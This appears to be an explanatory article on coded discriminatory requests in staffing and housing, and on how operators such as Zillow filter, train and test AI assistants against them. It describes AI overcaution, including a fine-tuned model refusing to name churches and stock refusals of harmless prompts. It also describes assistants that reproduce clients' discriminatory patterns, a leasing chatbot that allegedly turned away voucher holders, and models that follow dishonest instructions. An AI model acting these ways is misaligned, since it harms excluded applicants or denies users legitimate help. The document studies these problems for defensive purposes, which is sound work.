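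Adecco's staff in Belgium used the code "BBB", short for *Blanc Bleu Belge*, a breed of cattle. ABVV's *Echo* (2015), the newsletter of a trade union federation that sued Adecco, reports that they put it in internal files between 1995 and 2001 to mark clients who wanted no workers of foreign origin. About 100 client files were involved. LEF's *Stop Racisme in Uitzendsector* (2009), an activist group's account, dates the exposure to 2001 and says the code labelled native Belgian workers instead. Either way, a recruiter could match workers to clients without writing down anyone's origin.

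The criminal case failed because the authorities had broken Belgium's rules on the use of languages in legal proceedings. ABVV and SOS Racisme then brought a civil suit and in 2011 won the symbolic one euro they had asked for. In February 2015 an appeal court in Brussels raised the sum to €25,000. According to ABVV, the court held Adecco responsible for employees who had put profit ahead of the law without clear instructions from management. The operator of an assistant that learned to follow clients' discriminatory habits might likewise be held responsible, even if nobody at headquarters had ordered it.

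#### From "around 30" to "junior"

A later Belgian case shows an employer moving from plain words to coded ones. In 2018 a company looking for a plant manager rejected a 49-year-old candidate its recruitment agency had proposed, saying it wanted someone "around 30 years old". A 57-year-old man then applied and learned that the company was looking for a "junior profile". The agency put his application on hold, and a new advertisement appeared for a "Junior Plant Manager", asking for less experience.

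An employer had to pay a job applicant €30,000. The first court cleared the recruitment agency, but the Labour Court of Appeal in Ghent found it liable too, because it had withheld his application after hearing the employer's preference. The candidates it did send were aged 32, 23 and 27, according to L&E Global's *Belgium* (2025).

An assistant that saw only the last request, to rewrite the advertisement for a junior manager, would have had little reason for suspicion, because many jobs are junior. But this manager would lead the existing staff and run technical operations, so "junior" fitted the job badly, and the earlier emails removed any doubt. An assistant that can read a recruiter's inbox may therefore recognize a coded request that it would miss if it saw only a single prompt.

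#### "Guapos", "hockey players" and "small hands"

Dozens of former employees of Automation Personnel Services, an Alabama staffing agency with industrial clients across the American South, told Will Evans of the nonprofit newsroom Reveal that it had filled orders by race, sex and age. Some clients made such requests openly. Evans (2016), in *When companies hire temp workers by race, black applicants lose out*, reports that a manager at a Georgia factory asked a recruiter not to send "any black thugs". Others used code, asking for "country boys", "blue eyes" or a "vanilla cupcake", all of which meant white workers, according to a program summary from WJCT (2016). Alabama Today's *New report alleges discrimination by companies seeking temp workers* includes another request, for someone "like you and me".

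*Growing temp industry shuts out black workers, exploits Latinos*, published by The Chicago Reporter with Reveal, describes how Rosa Ceja accidentally learned the codes Chicago recruiters used. In 2014 she was supervising temporary workers at a packaging plant for an agency called Most Valuable Personnel (MVP). She asked its recruiters for more "heavies", which meant men, and they replied that they had only "guapos", Spanish for good-looking men. Her colleagues explained that "guapos" meant Black workers and that the client wanted "feos", Spanish for ugly men, which meant Latinos. MVP denied discriminating. The plant's president denied hiring by race but acknowledged asking for men for some jobs and women for others.

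Another former MVP dispatcher, Pamela Sanchez, described methods that did not require coded language. She said the agency had her hand out flyers in Spanish only, and that its drivers collected workers from Latino neighborhoods. She also said Black job seekers could not fill out an application unless there was an opening, while Latinos got the form immediately. A filter for suspicious words would not flag a request to "translate this flyer into Spanish and post it in Little Village".

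The American cases mostly ended in settlements, so courts seldom decided whether the codes meant what former employees said. Area Temps, an Ohio agency, paid $650,000 to settle a federal suit over terms including "chocolate cupcake" for young Black women and "small hands" for women (ABA Journal's *Temp Agency Pays $650K to Settle EEOC Suit*). Source One Staffing, near Chicago, denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $800,000 over federal claims about race, sex and disability (The Chicago Reporter).

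| Words used | Ordinary meaning | Meaning between client and agency |
|---|---|---|
| "BBR" | The colors of the French flag | White workers |
| "BBB" | A breed of cattle | No workers of foreign origin |
| "Hockey players" | Athletes | Young white men |
| "Guapos" | Good-looking men | Black workers |
| "Bilinguals" | People who speak two languages | Latino workers |
| "Small hands" | People with small hands | Women |
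| "Junior profile" | Someone early in a career | A younger applicant |

A request for "hockey players" is fairly easy to question because hockey is irrelevant to work on a packaging line. A request for "bilinguals", which a former MVP dispatcher said in a sworn statement was one of the agency's code words, is much harder to question because a plant whose supervisors speak Spanish may need workers who understand them. An assistant can look at how the employer applies the requirement, since an employer who wants Spanish speakers will accept a Black applicant who speaks Spanish.

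An assistant could also learn a private code without anyone explaining it. Suppose an agency gives it five years of orders and placements and asks it to fill new orders the same way. If clients who asked for "feos" always got Latino workers, the assistant can reproduce the pattern while treating the word as just another job category. Ceja asked what "guapo" meant, but an assistant could fill these orders without asking what "feos" means.

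Insiders exposed most of these codes, often after leaving or losing their jobs. Official records were less help. In 2015, Illinois legislators let a bill die that would have required staffing agencies to record the race and sex of every applicant. A 2017 law requires agencies to report the demographics of the people they hire, but WBEZ (2021) reported that worker advocates still saw discrimination at the application stage, where the codes included "hockey players" and "basketball players". A staffing agency that uses an assistant may have a full log of each client's requests, but the agency controls that log, and an assistant is less likely than a dismissed dispatcher to give the evidence to a lawyer.

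### How often do agents comply?

Researchers have posed as clients to test whether companies accept openly discriminatory requests. In Belgium, callers asked 250 companies that supply subsidized domestic help whether they could send a cleaner who was not of foreign origin. Such a request is illegal, but ABVV reports that 62 percent of the companies said yes.

SOS Racisme ran a similar test on French rental agencies in 2022. Callers to 136 agencies posed as a landlord who wanted only tenants of European appearance. About a quarter of the agencies agreed to screen out other applicants. Nearly as many refused to do the screening but would let the landlord do it. Researchers in the Netherlands and Belgium have also phoned rental agents while posing as landlords, and some agents were willing to exclude tenants by origin. Since July 2023, Dutch law has required landlords and rental agents to have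 a written procedure for preventing discrimination.

The French agencies that left the screening to the landlord avoided discriminating directly, but the excluded tenants were no better off. An assistant could do the same thing by refusing to rank applicants by origin and then, when asked, producing a table of their names, photographs and birthplaces, which the landlord could use to screen them by origin in a minute.

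These tests show what agents say by phone, which may differ from what they later do. They also leave out clients who never make an open request. In 2015, De Kamer, the lower house of Belgium's parliament, reported that 16 percent of domestic-help customers in 2010 and 2011 did not want a worker of foreign origin. Most of the companies surveyed had received discriminatory requests. Some customers made these requests indirectly, by becoming unusually demanding or complaining about the work until the company sent someone else.

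An assistant that handles complaints could easily misread that behavior. Suppose a customer rejects three Moroccan cleaners in a row, for lateness, streaky windows and "attitude", then praises a Belgian cleaner who was also late. Each complaint is ordinary on its own. An assistant that only tries to raise satisfaction scores will learn to send that customer Belgians without being asked.

The client may be passing on other people's prejudice, but the worker can still lose the job. CEPAG (2017) describes a Black butcher whom a staffing agency had placed in a Belgian supermarket. The head butcher ended the man's assignment after three days because some shoppers had complained about his skin color.

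Intermediaries also have money at stake. Garnier's contract provided 7 percent of Districom's revenue in 2000, and the French appeal court treated the wish to keep the contract as part of the explanation. A language model has no contract to lose, but it may still be no more likely than a human agent to refuse. In a 2025 experiment published in *Nature* by Nils Köbis and colleagues, participants told either a person or a language model how to report dice rolls that earned the participants money. The models followed openly dishonest instructions considerably more often than the human helpers did.

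Participants in that study also cheated far more when they could set a vague goal, such as maximizing profit, than when they had to report the rolls themselves. A landlord who tells a chatbot to "find the right sort of tenant" is similarly setting a vague goal and leaving the chatbot to work out the rest. The experiment was about dice rather than hiring or renting, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested, so we cannot use its rates to estimate how often today's assistants would exclude a tenant.

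### When software is the intermediary

A landlord's instruction to a chatbot can exclude people without anyone typing a coded phrase. In 2023 Open Communities, a fair housing group near Chicago, sued Harbor Group Management, which runs apartment complexes, and PERQ, which supplied its leasing chatbot. According to the suit, when people asked about paying with a housing voucher, the chatbot told them the properties did not accept vouchers. Open Communities argued that this affected Black renters most. The parties settled in early 2024, so the court never ruled on how responsible either company was.

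The alleged wording was plain, and the chatbot made renters more likely to hear it. A human leasing clerk might forget the policy, make an exception or feel uneasy about it, but a chatbot can give every voucher holder the same answer at any hour. It also leaves a transcript, which makes the policy easier to prove. Illinois banned discrimination by source of income statewide at the start of 2023, so an answer that a landlord wrote in 2022 could have become unlawful in parts of the state while the chatbot kept giving it.

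Advertising platforms can shut people out even earlier, by never showing them an ad for the home. In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta, the owner of Facebook, of discriminating in how it delivered housing ads, and settled the case the same day. One complaint was about a tool that took an advertiser's list of customers and found other users who resembled them. A landlord whose tenants were all white could upload their names and reach more people like them without mentioning race or even thinking about it.

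The other complaint concerned Meta's own choices. Few advertisers can pay to reach everyone in the audience they pick, so Meta's software chooses who sees an advertisement by predicting who is likely to respond. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested this by buying job advertisements with identical targeting. Their advertisements for lumber work reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male, while those for taxi companies reached one that was 75 percent Black, though the researchers had not asked for either result. The words and pictures of an advertisement can therefore influence who sees it as well as who feels welcome.

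Meta agreed to drop the tool and pay a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also agreed to build a system to reduce these differences. The system compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone in the audience the advertiser chose, by sex and estimated race, and adjusts delivery when the two groups differ. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of the advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by race.

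This approach does not depend on guessing what any advertiser meant. Its two weaknesses are that Meta has to estimate users' race to check for racial gaps, and that the comparison starts with the audience the advertiser picked, so it misses people the advertiser left out. The settlement, which required Meta to keep the system running, was due to expire on June 27, 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies to housing advertisements on Facebook, but a future plaintiff would have to show a violation without relying on the settlement's targets.

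### A listing for "quiet young professionals"

Suppose a landlord in Chicago asks an assistant for "a listing aimed at quiet young professionals" for a one-bedroom apartment. The legal test is how an ordinary reader would take the listing, though the landlord probably means no harm. Other listings use the phrase, and his last tenant may have been noisy.

All three words describe the tenant rather than the apartment, and together they could discourage parents, older renters and people who live on benefits. The assistant can recognize this without deciding whether the landlord is prejudiced.

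It can ask what he is hoping to get from such a tenant. If he wants quiet nights, reliable rent and someone who will value the fast internet, the listing could read:

> This one-bedroom apartment is on a quiet street, ten minutes' walk from the train. It has fiber internet and space for a desk. Quiet hours are from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The same income and rental-history requirements apply to every applicant.

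The young professional will still find this attractive, and so may a retired teacher or a nurse with a small child. The quiet hours must apply to everyone, and the landlord should not use them as an excuse to evict a family whose baby cries at night. His income requirement must also treat vouchers fairly, since Illinois protects voucher holders.

A landlord who wants to advertise a listing on Facebook may ask the assistant to aim it at people aged 22 to 35. Meta removed age targeting for American housing ads in 2019, after a settlement with fair housing groups. The landlord might get some of the same effect by choosing a photograph of people in their twenties drinking on a roof, because the picture can affect both who responds and who the software shows the ad to. A photograph of the apartment would be safer and more informative.

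The phrase "quiet young professionals" could do the most damage in a landlord's instructions for a leasing chatbot. If told to prioritize these applicants, the chatbot would have to guess who qualifies, perhaps from an applicant's email address, writing style or mention of a daughter. What was a vague hint in an advertisement would become a rule for offering viewings, and applicants who got slow replies would not know the rule existed. The chatbot could instead offer viewings in the order people asked for them and apply the published requirements to everyone.

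As with a buyer, the landlord's reaction to the listing may show what he wanted. If he asks for a line about the gym, he was probably just trying to fill the apartment. If he complains that the listing "will bring in families", he has said he wants to keep out people with children, and the assistant should not help him find a subtler way to do it. Even if he were exempt from much of the Fair Housing Act because he lived in the building and it had no more than four apartments, he still could not advertise that preference.

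## How is a model trained to tell coded requests from innocent ones?

Developers can train the assistant itself to tell coded requests from innocent ones, or they can train a separate filter that checks the messages going into and out of it. Zillow has published work on both approaches and documented its methods unusually well. Its filter does well on requests that name a group but has more trouble with coded ones, partly because of how Zillow made the filter's training examples.

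### Zillow's prompt, stop list and classifier

Zillow's *Navigating Fair Housing Guardrails in LLMs* (2024) compares three methods on three sample queries. Zillow wanted to block a query about neighborhoods with Indian residents and one about apartments that do not accept Section 8 vouchers, and to answer one about homes with features for people with disabilities.

The quickest method is to add an instruction to the prompt, the text an operator gives a model before the conversation starts. Zillow told the model to refuse queries that "include references to protected classes", and named disability among them. The model followed this instruction and refused all three queries, because anyone who asks for an accessible home refers to disability. The instruction would not have covered "somewhere safe, if you know what I mean", which mentions no protected class.

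An operator could write a better instruction, such as telling the model not to choose places based on who lives there. But a model's answers can vary even with the same prompt, and Zillow wanted to be certain of blocking the worst requests.

A stop list provides that certainty. The program looks for forbidden words and gives a fixed reply when it finds one, but it cannot take the rest of the sentence into account. Listing "Indian" blocks questions about Indian Wells, a city in California, and about homes near the National Museum of the American Indian in Washington, while leaving it out lets the query about Indian neighborhoods through. Listing "disabilities" would block the query about accessible homes.

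Zillow addressed this by listing only phrases that are rarely used innocently, such as "do not accept Section 8", which would catch one of the two queries it wanted to block. Even that phrase can be innocent, since a voucher holder might ask which buildings do not accept Section 8 so that she can skip them.

The third method was a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort text into categories. It handled all three queries correctly. Zillow still used all three methods together, applying the stop list to the worst phrases and the classifier to everything else, and keeping the instruction in the prompt. The system checks the user's message before it reaches the model and the model's answer before it reaches the user.

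In May 2024, Zillow released the classifier for anyone to use. It only detects a problem, and developers decide how their assistant responds (Zillow, *Breaking new ground in generative AI*, 2024).

### How the FairHome classifier learned

Zillow needed thousands of examples of housing discrimination to train a classifier, but most of the real queries it collected were harmless. Bagalkotkar and colleagues therefore used synthetic examples for many of the violations in FairHome, a dataset of about 75,000 examples.

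The training data began with search-engine queries and questions that people had asked through Zillow's plugin for ChatGPT. Legal experts, including one who had spent over a decade implementing fair housing law at a federal enforcement agency, wrote more examples by hand. The experts also listed protected traits and discriminatory phrases, and a language model worked these into the harmless queries. For example, given "neighborhoods for renting a home in Austin" and the phrase "housing vouchers", the model would write a request for Austin neighborhoods that allow vouchers. That request is lawful, but a phrase about refusing vouchers would have produced a violation.

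The language model also answered the queries so the classifier could learn to check answers. Annotators labeled the answers to discriminatory queries one sentence at a time, because a long answer might contain only one bad sentence. For answers to harmless queries, a language model proposed the labels and a person reviewed them. Three annotators labeled the first 100 examples together and adjusted the guidelines where they disagreed. They then divided the rest, so most of those labels reflect one person's judgment. To get more examples, the team paraphrased sentences, translated them into another language and back, and swapped words and neighboring letters.

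About 78 percent of the examples contain no explicit reference to a protected trait. If nearly all of these are labeled "compliant", as seems likely, the classifier has learned that a message without such a reference is harmless. That rule works well for most messages but poorly for coded requests, whose senders avoid naming the group.

The classifier is a version of BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. BERT is much smaller than current language models, which makes it fast enough to check every message. It splits a sentence into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000, represents each piece as 768 numbers, and passes them through 12 layers that adjust each piece's numbers according to the surrounding pieces. This lets it treat "Indian" differently in "Indian Wells" and "Indian neighborhoods".

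The classifier outputs a probability *p* that the text is discriminatory. During training, the penalty for each example is −log *p* if the text is discriminatory and −log(1 − *p*) if it is not. The penalty for a discriminatory text is about 0.1 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes change the model most. The team used 80 percent of the data for training and went through it twice.

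The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags any request with a probability above it. A lower threshold raises *recall*, the share of discriminatory requests that the system flags, but usually lowers *precision*, the share of flagged requests that are discriminatory. F1 combines the two into one score, which is low if either is low.

Bagalkotkar and colleagues compared their classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, with a block list and four language models. They asked each language model whether a text followed fair housing and lending law, once with no examples and once with 11 labeled ones.

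| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block list | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B, with examples | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large, no examples | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
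| Mistral Large, with examples | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| FairHome classifier | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Without examples, GPT-4 raised no false alarms but missed 62 percent of the violations. In some of these cases, it may have applied a narrower standard than Zillow, which labeled as violations some requests that a lawyer could reasonably allow. When given examples that showed Zillow's standard, all four models caught more violations, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 also flagged more harmless queries.

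The comparison used only 100 queries. The published scores are all consistent with 50 discriminatory queries and 50 harmless ones, in which case the classifier caught 42 of the discriminatory queries and raised no false alarms. With so few queries, its true recall could plausibly be from about 71 to 92 percent, and its true false alarm rate could be as high as 6 percent. The queries also came from the same project as the training data, so the results are weak evidence of how well the classifier handles wording that Zillow's experts didn't think of.

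The language models in the table are all several generations old, and a current one would probably do better than GPT-4 did, at least when given examples. The labels are also dated, because the annotators finished before Trainor (2026) set out HUD's current interpretation of steering. The classifier is still in use, and Zillow (2026) said in March that it checks both questions and answers in AI Mode in real time. But Zillow does not appear to have published newer precision and recall figures or a comparison with 2026 models.

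### Why most flags could be wrong

Most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it has excellent test scores, because discriminatory requests are much rarer in use than in tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 10,000 housing requests and that 100 of them are discriminatory. A filter with a recall of 0.84 flags 84 of those. If it also flags 2 percent of the 9,900 harmless requests, it raises 198 false alarms. Only 84 of its 282 flags are correct, so its precision is about 30 percent.

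On a test with 50 discriminatory queries and 50 harmless ones, the same filter would correctly flag about 42 queries and wrongly flag one, for a precision of 98 percent. The precision differs between the two cases only because the mix of requests differs.

Precision therefore depends heavily on the false alarm rate. At 0.2 percent, the filter would wrongly flag about 20 of the 10,000 requests and its precision would rise to 81 percent. At 6 percent, the highest rate consistent with Zillow's small test, it would wrongly flag 594 and its precision would fall to 12 percent. Zillow understandably gives priority to recall, because a missed violation may break the law, but someone still has to decide how many harmless requests the filter may flag to catch each extra violation. That depends on whether flagged requests are refused, which would leave the 198 innocent people without an answer, or only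 get a second look, which would affect them little.

Nobody seems to have published how often people send coded requests to housing assistants. The closest real-world figure comes from restaurant reviews. Some Chinese-speaking customers in the United States disguise complaints so that they look like praise to the owner or in machine translation. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews and found such code in 19 (0.35 percent).

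They then searched for more coded reviews and built a collection of 7,744 reviews, of which 900, or about 12 percent, were coded. The best of the five models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.79. Those scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the ordinary reviews, if the test covered the whole collection. At that rate, it would flag about 15 of the 19 coded reviews in the original 5,391, along with roughly 167 ordinary ones, and its precision would fall to 8 percent. That figure is a rough estimate and probably a little low, because the larger collection included ordinary reviews that the researchers had chosen because they looked coded.

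An operator could estimate its own rate of discriminatory requests by having people read a random sample of conversations. If the rate were about 1 percent, a sample of 1,000 would contain around ten. The readers would need to see whole conversations rather than single lines.

### Training the assistant itself

An assistant that has learned to tell coded requests from innocent ones can answer the lawful part of a request and leave out the rest, whereas a filter can only stop a message or let it through.

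Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to follow fair housing rules. They had worked out with Zillow's lawyers that the model should refuse hateful requests, and that when a request might lead to a violation, it should explain why, answer a general, lawful version of the request, and refer the user to a specialist if necessary.

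GPT-4o wrote the answers for the model to imitate. After the team removed near-duplicates, the training data contained 16,610 ordinary property questions, 7,162 requests that called for the fair housing behavior, and 1,716 longer conversations. In head-to-head comparisons on safety, an automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original in 85 percent of cases and never preferred the original. Against GPT-4o, the trained model won 48 percent of comparisons, lost 7 percent, and tied the rest.

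The results on plain violations are good, but the model could not have learned much from this design about innocent requests that resemble violations. The team drew the fair housing requests from FairHome's violations, kept those the classifier was most confident about, and told GPT-4o to treat each one as a potential violation. The model therefore trained on clear violations and ordinary property questions, with little in between. It could still have scored well even if it had started lecturing parents for using the phrase "family-friendly".

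Training may make the model too cautious, as one of the team's own examples suggests. A user who mentioned being Christian asked for neighborhoods in Irvine, California, with beach access that suited their beliefs. GPT-4o suggested neighborhoods and named churches in them. The trained model said it could not recommend places by religion, then described several areas near the coast without mentioning a church. Zillow's annotators generally accept requests for nearby places of worship, so the model could have listed churches as it might list parks.

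#### Pairs that differ in one detail

If the word "voucher" appears only in the discriminatory requests in the training data, a model can get every example right by reacting to that word. Developers can prevent this by including pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as "write an ad for a building that accepts vouchers" and "write an ad for a building that refuses vouchers." Only the first ad is lawful in New York, so the model has to learn the difference between accepting and refusing vouchers to get both requests right.

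A small number of well-chosen examples can reduce wrong refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that finds which words and phrases in harmful training requests trigger refusals, then builds harmless requests around them. Training on 248 of these requests produced far fewer wrong refusals than training on about 22,000 harmless general-purpose examples, few of which would have resembled a harmful request.

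The two prompts in a pair can also share a topic but differ in what the user wants done. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs a prompt asking for a factual explanation of a political event or institution with one asking the model to argue for a side. Adding such pairs sharply reduced wrong refusals, and the model still refused most of the requests it was meant to refuse. A housing version might pair "what is the halal shopping like in this suburb?" with "write something to put Muslims off this suburb".

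Another approach, contrastive learning, trains a model to push apart the numbers it uses internally to represent two groups of examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this to 250 harmless prompts that sound toxic and 500 that are toxic. The 250 harmless prompts come from a test that the researchers also use to measure wrong refusals, so their results on four other tests are better evidence.

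*The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share sensitive keywords. Its instructions ruled out harmless prompts with an obvious protective purpose, such as explaining a security measure, because models almost never refuse those and so learn nothing from them. Only 16 pairs covered harassment, discrimination, hate speech and defamation combined. A housing operator that relied on general safety data would get very little training material on steering and would have to write its own.

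Paired examples cannot teach a model to tell a coded request from an innocent one when a parent and a prejudiced home buyer type the same words. In that case, the training data should give both people the same answer, one that recommends places based on commute and crime figures.

#### Reasons instead of stock refusals

The answers in the training data matter as much as the requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) suspected that stock phrases such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" teach a model to react to alarming words. They trained several copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the answers to the harmful requests.

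Copies of the model trained on a stock refusal followed by a reason answered only 39 percent of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and one refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Copies trained on the reason alone answered 71 percent, or 80 percent when the reason also named the particular act, such as counterfeiting, instead of "this kind of behavior". On two sets of harmful requests, the share that the model answered rose only slightly, from 2 percent to 4 and 5 percent.

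The experiment did not cover housing, but the idea applies easily there. Training a model on the answer "I can't discuss religion and neighborhoods" could make it wary of every question about a mosque. The answer "choosing a street because few Muslims live there is religious discrimination" identifies the problem, which is absent when someone asks for a home a short walk from Friday prayers.

#### Ranked answers

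Bagalkotkar and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label may oversimplify housing questions. An alternative is to rank several answers to the same request. For "a safe area near my office", annotators might produce this order:

1. Compare burglary and assault rates in areas within commuting distance, and name the source.
2. Ask what "safe" means to the user, without suggesting anywhere.
3. Refuse.
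4. Suggest areas with few Black residents.

Four ranked answers yield six pairs of a better and a worse answer. Developers can train on these with direct preference optimization, a method from 2023. For each pair, the model tries to reduce this quantity:

−log σ( β × [ log( *p*(better) / *p*₀(better) ) − log( *p*(worse) / *p*₀(worse) ) ] )

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behavior. The quantity falls as training raises the probability of the better answer relative to that of the worse one. In this basic form, preferring the crime figures to a clarifying question counts as much as preferring them to racial steering. Developers can add a margin so that the second preference counts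 for more, since the gap in quality between the answers is larger.

General-purpose preference data may not help much with sensitive requests. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on 6,000 preference pairs that Anthropic published, and a judge found the answers more helpful for only two of the models. The pairs did not focus on discrimination, so the experiment does not show how well preference rankings written for housing requests would work.

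Finer grades are also harder to predict than yes or no. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to place online posts on a six-level scale of radicalization. The best classifier reached an F1 of 62 out of 100, averaged across the levels. Annotators ranking housing answers would also disagree about neighboring grades, such as whether a clarifying question is better than a cautious answer.

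#### Written principles

Developers can also write down principles and train a model to apply them, which gives it a basis for judging requests that resemble none of its examples. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model criticized and revised its own answers using a list of principles. Manoranjan and colleagues apply principles to the request as well as the answer.

The method starts with eleven principles, written under the supervision of a philosophy professor. The main one is John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting someone. Another, from Joel Feinberg, is to take the least restrictive step that prevents the harm. The model assumes that the user means well, rewrites the request to bring out a legitimate need, and revises its first answer to meet that need. A second model then compares the two answers and discards any revision that is not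 more helpful. The first model trains on the original requests paired with the remaining revisions, so it no longer has to rewrite anything when it answers a user.

Before any training, rewriting greatly improved the answers of capable models. With Qwen3.5 27B, the judge preferred the revised answer on about 70 percent of the prompts in one dataset and the original on under 4 percent. Rewriting worsened the answers of Mistral 7B, a much weaker model. After training, five of the models still refused between 81.5 and 95.5 percent of 200 requests that should be refused.

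Assuming good faith works well for ambiguous phrases. A model that does this would treat "a safe area" as a question about crime and traffic. Another principle, against examining some users more suspiciously than others, could protect a Muslim family asking about mosques.

The harm principle, however, fits some coded requests poorly. Under one of the guidelines, the model should not interfere where it cannot clearly establish harm to a third party. A landlord who asks for "quiet professional couples" harms applicants who will never appear in the conversation, and the model cannot identify any of them. Principles for housing would have to define excluding unnamed applicants, or leaving out a neighborhood because of its residents, as harm.

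#### Earlier messages

FairHome's labels apply to single queries and single sentences, so a classifier trained on them does not learn to use earlier messages. Madani and colleagues trained their model on conversations, but they generated these in much the same way as their ordinary property questions. The conversations would have taught the model to keep up a discussion, but not to reinterpret a request after a revealing remark. Zillow says its staff reviewed hundreds of multi-turn instructions likely to produce a violation in its ChatGPT app. This review is a form of testing and may also guide later training.

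Training data could pair the same last message with different conversation histories. "Show me more like the second one" is harmless after "I liked the park" but is a request for steering after "fewer of those people". The model would have to use the history to get both right.

Context greatly helps a model work out what a word means. De Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to define slang from Incels, a forum for misogynist men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. It defined 44.7 percent of the terms correctly with no context, and 90.3 percent with fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. On Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, it defined 73.5 percent correctly with ten posts, perhaps because users there rely more on acronyms and symbols that context does not explain.

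But when the task was to decide whether a word was in-group language at all, example posts led most models to flag more words, including both real in-group terms and ordinary words. De Kock and colleagues suggest that the models were reacting to the name of the forum. A housing assistant could similarly treat everything else a user asks for as code after one awkward remark. Training conversations should therefore include users who say something clumsy, then make an ordinary request and get an ordinary answer.

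### Codes that are not on any list

Most research on detecting coded language deals with social media, reviews and extremist forums rather than housing. The scores below come from tests of different difficulty, so they cannot be used to rank the models.

| Material | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Words from Stormfront | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 |
| Words from Incels | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 |
| Chinese-language reviews | GPT-5-mini | 0.74 |
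| Chinese-language reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 |
| TikTok and Bluesky posts | GPT-5.4 | 0.77 |
| The same posts, with a guide to how codes work | GPT-5.4 | 0.84 |

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) labeled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. It gave models a guide to eleven ways of hiding a meaning, such as changing the spelling, using a word that sounds similar or giving an ordinary phrase a new sense, rather than a list of known codes. GPT-5.4 did better with this guide in its prompt than with no guide or with any of four older classifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 also improved, but by less. Two of the older classifications made GPT-5.4 perform slightly worse than it did with no guide, apparently because they covered too few ways of hiding a meaning.

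A list of codes goes out of date because people stop using a code once outsiders recognize it. Firoozfar and colleagues found that conventional classifiers also do poorly on new keywords. They trained two classifiers on labeled posts and tested them on posts built around different keywords. Neither classified more than 68.4 percent of the posts correctly, compared with about 55 percent for calling every post uncoded. The language models all did much better without any such training, because they could work out some unfamiliar codes from the sentence.

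New codes are easier to catch when they reuse parts of existing ones. Incels coin many words from pieces such as "-cel" and "-maxx", and when de Kock and colleagues removed the words built from the most common pieces, the best F1 score for the incel forum fell from 80 to 71. Housing codes rarely have such parts, and the spelling of "safe", "hockey players" or "people like us" doesn't reveal a coded meaning.

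Of the eleven methods, the closest to these phrases is giving an existing expression a new, shared meaning. With the guide, GPT-5.4 caught 71 percent of the posts that used this method, its lowest rate for any of the eleven, compared with 95 percent of those that used ciphers and similar systems. A reader can notice a cipher without being able to read it, but would have to know that the job is on a packaging line to find "hockey players" odd.

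When GPT-5.4 marked the exact words that carried a hidden meaning, the guide raised its recall from 48 to 62 percent but lowered its precision from 79 to 71 percent. About 45 percent of the posts in this test were coded, a far higher share than any housing assistant is likely to see. Firoozfar and colleagues say their method could help with initial screening but cannot justify automatic enforcement. They also point out that knowing how someone hid a meaning does not reveal why, and that vulnerable people use code to protect themselves.

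Even a model that knows every public code will miss a private one, such as the Chicago recruiters' "guapos" and "feos". An operator would have a better chance of finding such a code by looking at results than at words. If an agency sends only Latino workers to fill one client's orders for "feos", but sends a mix of people to fill other orders for the same kind of work, a reviewer has good reason to ask what the word means.

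## How can an assistant be tested for its handling of coded requests?

Testers can send an assistant two requests that differ in one detail, such as the user's race or whether the user wants to live near a mosque or away from one, and compare the answers. Fair housing groups have long tested human agents this way. Assistants are far cheaper to test than people, but they can answer the same request differently each time, so one pair of conversations proves very little.

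### Paired tests of human agents

Home seekers rarely learn how an agent treated anyone else. In a paired test like the one in *Havens*, two testers of different races claim similar finances and ask for the same kind of home. If the agent shows one of them fewer homes, the reason is either race or chance.

HUD has sponsored four national studies of racial discrimination with this method since 1977. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes the fourth, which covered more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Each test paired a white tester with a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and a similar age, and both could clearly afford the home. Agents seldom refused to meet minority testers, but on average they told them about fewer homes and showed them fewer. Hispanic home buyers were the exception.

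| Testers, compared with white partners | Homes renters heard about | Homes renters saw | Homes buyers heard about | Homes buyers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
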